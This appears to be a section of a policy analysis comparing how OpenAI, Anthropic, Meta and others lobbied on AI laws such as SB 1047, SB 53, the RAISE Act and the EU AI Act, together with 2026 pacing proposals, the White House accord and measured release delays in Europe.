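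OpenAI argued in August 2024 that California's SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Meta said the bill would discourage open releases because the state might hold a developer responsible for harm done with a model that someone else had modified. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI raised similar concerns for open-source developers. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company, xAI.

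Anthropic asked California legislators to amend SB 1047 by removing the state's power to sue before any harm occurred and dropping a planned new regulator. Legislators made most of these changes, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Anthropic, the lab most sympathetic to the bill, had therefore helped weaken the part most likely to delay a release. Newsom still vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them.

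A year later, Newsom signed a narrower bill from Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a safety report by the time they release a new frontier model and report serious incidents to the state. The law does not let the state delay or block a release, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law may still affect timing slightly, because a developer can no longer release a model and publish its safety report a month later, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025.

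New York also weakened its RAISE Act. The legislature passed a version in June 2025 that banned deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained that developers could face multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53 by dropping the ban and cutting the fines.

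Illinois has since passed a frontier safety law too. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised all three states for moving the country towards a common baseline. OpenAI had opposed or declined to endorse both of Wiener's bills, and its approval came after the requirements had become milder.

### The EU AI Act and open models

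The EU AI Act goes further than the laws in California and New York because it lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model or order it withdrawn from the market. Those powers took effect in August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce.

The EU AI Act exempts open-source developers from some duties, such as writing technical documentation for regulators. Hugging Face, EleutherAI, GitHub and other groups had asked lawmakers in 2023 to loosen the rules for open projects. But the exemption does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Meta used almost four times as many for the largest version of Llama 3.1. The open-source groups therefore won relief mainly for models well behind the frontier.

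OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Act's code of practice in July 2025. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. For the most capable models, developers that promised openness do not seem to have faced lighter rules or been more cooperative.

### A federal bar on state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that May. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in The New York Times and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many state attorneys general and governors from both parties had also objected, so Anthropic's opposition was probably not decisive.

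The idea of overriding state AI laws came back in several forms. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal them. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a White House proposal to override state laws, but Congress had not enacted it. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft federal bill from June 2026, combines transparency rules and independent audits with a section on "federalization".

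The next day, OpenAI published its own plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposes a national framework based on what the states have already agreed on. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical reading by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that OpenAI gave far more detail on overriding state law than on how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would assess models. If Congress adopted the plan as written, state rules could disappear before a working replacement existed.

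Eight days later, Anthropic published a rival plan that would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed safety tests. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a deployment. Amodei has also argued that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

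### Where lobbying contradicted public statements

OpenAI has the longest record of asking for regulation in general while opposing specific rules. In May 2023 Altman urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. A month later, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had privately pressed EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. Those positions are compatible, because GPT-3 was much weaker than the models Altman wanted licensed. But in 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", which is harder to reconcile with his 2023 testimony.

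Outside audits are a more recent example. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint called for large developers to commission independent audits every year, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI could answer that it wants one national audit instead of fifty state ones, but until Congress acts, defeating state mandates leaves those states without mandatory audits.

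Some of the lobbying comes from executives rather than the company. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has been a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. The fund chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that some of OpenAI's public proposals on audits and incident reporting were good ideas, but cited this lobbying as a reason for doubt. Brockman's donations are his own, so they are weaker evidence of OpenAI's position than its letters on particular bills.

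Anthropic's lobbying has been closer to its public statements. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The main exception is that it openly asked for changes to SB 1047. Meta was also fairly consistent, since it publicly opposed most of these rules.

The closed labs have tried not to look as if they want to ban their open-weight competitors. OpenAI signed a letter supporting American open-weight models and wrote that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open weights, though it has called for a crackdown on developers that copy closed models on an industrial scale, according to Willison.

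### Calls to slow down in 2026

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which later passed 1,300 signatures. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and two of his co-founders among the signatories. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

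The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask any lab to slow down yet, although the letter's title suggests a larger request. They also wrote that competitive pressure made it impossible for one lab to slow down alone, which is the problem Gan's case for a common rule addresses.

On 3 September 2026, five state legislators called on the labs to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outside bodies could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. Such an agreement might need government approval, since competitors who jointly limit what they produce can break antitrust law.

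Amodei published a plan nine days later. He asked every lab to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. He also asked democratic governments and industry to control the pace together, and the United States to seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the danger worse but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of the company that was winning.

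On 30 November Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI improving itself, and government control over the pace of the frontier (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The limit on self-improvement might require a lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, because he thinks AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

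Anthropic's own commitment is much smaller, a wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), which attributes the difference to competition and investors. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

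The 14-day wait delays use of the new model by Anthropic's own researchers and may delay later models, but it does not stop Anthropic from selling the new model in the meantime. The six-week training delay is more likely to affect the public, unless Anthropic makes up the time by shortening its tests.

On the same day, OpenAI published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman argued for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want labs to agree on these limits. Before passing each new capability threshold, a lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. OpenAI suggested tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

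In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) quotes OpenAI's phrase "evolving limits" and calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. A limit that evolves could indeed rise each time a lab reached it. Still, requiring proof of safeguards before each step is closer to the licensing Altman supported in 2023 than to the approval process he rejected in 2025.

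### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules to suit itself. Anthropic could benefit from costly testing rules because, unlike a new competitor, it can afford hundreds of compliance staff.

The charge of regulatory capture does not fit the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November well, however. The waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier, so it would bind the leader first. If Anthropic is three months ahead and has to wait 60 to 90 days before using its best model for research, its rivals can spend most of those three months catching up. The rule would help Anthropic only if it were behind or if the rule also delayed its rivals. The charge is stronger against requirements that every developer must meet, whatever its size. SB 53 avoids much of this problem by reserving its heaviest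 duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Others distrust the warnings. Scientific American reported that sceptics saw Anthropic's June call as a business strategy that drew regulators' attention to frontier AI while the company kept racing to develop it. Anthropic has since delayed a training run at its own expense, which is some evidence against that view.

The federal government has so far shown little interest in limiting the pace of frontier AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China wouldn't. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton,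 2026). But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that a bill would still have to survive a presidential veto.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

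The signatories agreed to safety audits but not to any limit on speed or any penalties. Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race because each lab still has as much to gain from speeding up. Better safety work could still reduce the danger. In Gan's example, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54% if all three labs must use 25% of their computing power for safety research instead of 5%, and to about 4% if a common rule also limits their speed.

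The accord might still delay individual models. An outside evaluator could find a problem that a board felt it couldn't ignore, and OpenAI's safety committee has already caused delays just by asking for more information. But under the accord, the company still decides how to respond to an evaluator's findings.

### How much do European rules delay releases?

The best measurements come from Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. For each release, the researchers compared availability in the EU and UK with that in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

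GovAI found that 11% of releases were late or absent in the EU and 7% in the UK, a total of 68 cases, apparently counting each market separately. It tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. On that estimate, regulation delayed or prevented about one in 13 possible European launches. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

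Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, particularly when companies wanted to train on personal data. Products that handled images, audio or live video had more trouble than those limited to text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, though its rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study and were not yet enforceable. Euronews (2026), however, lists the AI Act among the laws companies most often cite to explain why European consumers get AI products late.

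Meta withheld or delayed about 26% of its releases in the EU, more than any other company in the study. From 2024 it barred people and companies based in the EU from using some of its open models that could interpret images. People in the EU could still download the weights, so this delay depended on users obeying the licence. Meta was also campaigning against EU regulation at the time, which gave it a reason to make the rules look burdensome. GovAI relied on public explanations, so some cases it attributed to regulation may partly reflect this kind of campaigning.

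Few of these delays affected the best model available. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capability index. The EU waited 71 days in 2024 for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the top model, but European developers could use it through the API from the first day. GovAI found no late or missing public releases in the first five months of 2026.

The method can't detect a delay that a rule causes everywhere at once. If a company spent an extra month on privacy checks required by the EU and then launched worldwide on the same day, GovAI would record no delay. The study therefore measures how much longer Europeans waited than Americans, and may understate the total effect of regulation on release dates.

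### The American interventions of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the US government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, and the detailed framework behind the order was still secret in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it.

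Thirty days is slightly longer than any testing window outside evaluators are known to have had in 2025 and early 2026. This period need not delay a release, because a lab can give the government access while it finishes its own tests. But a lab that normally releases a model two weeks after finishing it would have to wait about two weeks longer.

The government soon went beyond voluntary access. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, presumably because it could not reliably check every user's nationality, and restored them on 1 July. Officials then decided that GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to postpone its full release and divide access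 into tiers, as Fortune (2026) reported.

| Delay | Who chose it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First version of Claude, 2022–23 | Anthropic | Most of a year |
| Largest GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | 9 months |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | OpenAI | 7 months |
| Claude 3 Opus web version in the EU, 2024 | Anthropic, probably because of EU rules | 71 days |
| From Mythos Preview to Fable 5, 2026 | Anthropic | 63 days |
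| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6, June–July 2026 | US government | Probably about two weeks |

The labs' delays were longer than the government's, but most of the long ones date from before the labs had large businesses to protect. Anthropic's nine-week delay with Mythos Preview is the only recent voluntary delay of known length that clearly exceeds the government's 19 days. Its advantage was that partners used the time to repair software. The sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 interrupted people who already relied on it and gave defenders less chance to prepare.

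The government could nevertheless hold back two competitors within a few weeks of each other, which no lab can do. If it applied the same rule to both, neither would gain much by hurrying. But in June it acted case by case under powers meant for exports, so labs could not predict which model would be next or how long a suspension would last. That uncertainty might even encourage a lab to release a model quickly, before officials could examine it.

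### Would governments have acted anyway?

The strongest evidence that these labs influenced the law is that California's SB 53 makes developers publish the kind of safety framework that Anthropic introduced in 2023 and its rivals later adopted. Legislators could require such a document fairly easily because the companies affected already had one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the emerging consensus as a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". California might still have passed a law without the labs' voluntary policies, but it would probably have been different, and perhaps stricter.

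The labs had less influence over whether laws passed. Wiener wrote both Californian bills, and Newsom vetoed the one that Anthropic cautiously favoured. He later signed SB 53, which was shaped by the advice of an expert group he had set up after the veto. Anthropic's endorsement may have made it easier to say that SB 53 would not harm the industry. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before Anthropic had released anything. But the rules for general-purpose models came later, and ChatGPT gave lawmakers a pressing reason to write them.

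Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview probably changed federal policy. Axios credits it with pushing the Trump administration, which had resisted regulation, to act as the industry's gatekeeper. OpenAI released a model with similar hacking skills 16 days later, so officials would soon have faced the same problem anyway. But a lab that said less about the danger might have given them less reason to act. Anthropic then became the first company to lose access to its own market under the new policy.

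Labs with a public mission did not all take the same side. OpenAI's position on SB 1047 was closer to Meta's than to Anthropic's, while Musk supported the bill, which would have covered his for-profit lab, xAI. OpenAI spread the idea of national safety standards, but it also tried to replace state laws before those standards existed.

Under existing law, OpenAI's charitable status let the attorneys general of California and Delaware demand concessions in 2025, including a rule that safety decisions be based only on the company's mission. They could not have demanded the same of Google or Meta, which had no charitable assets to protect.
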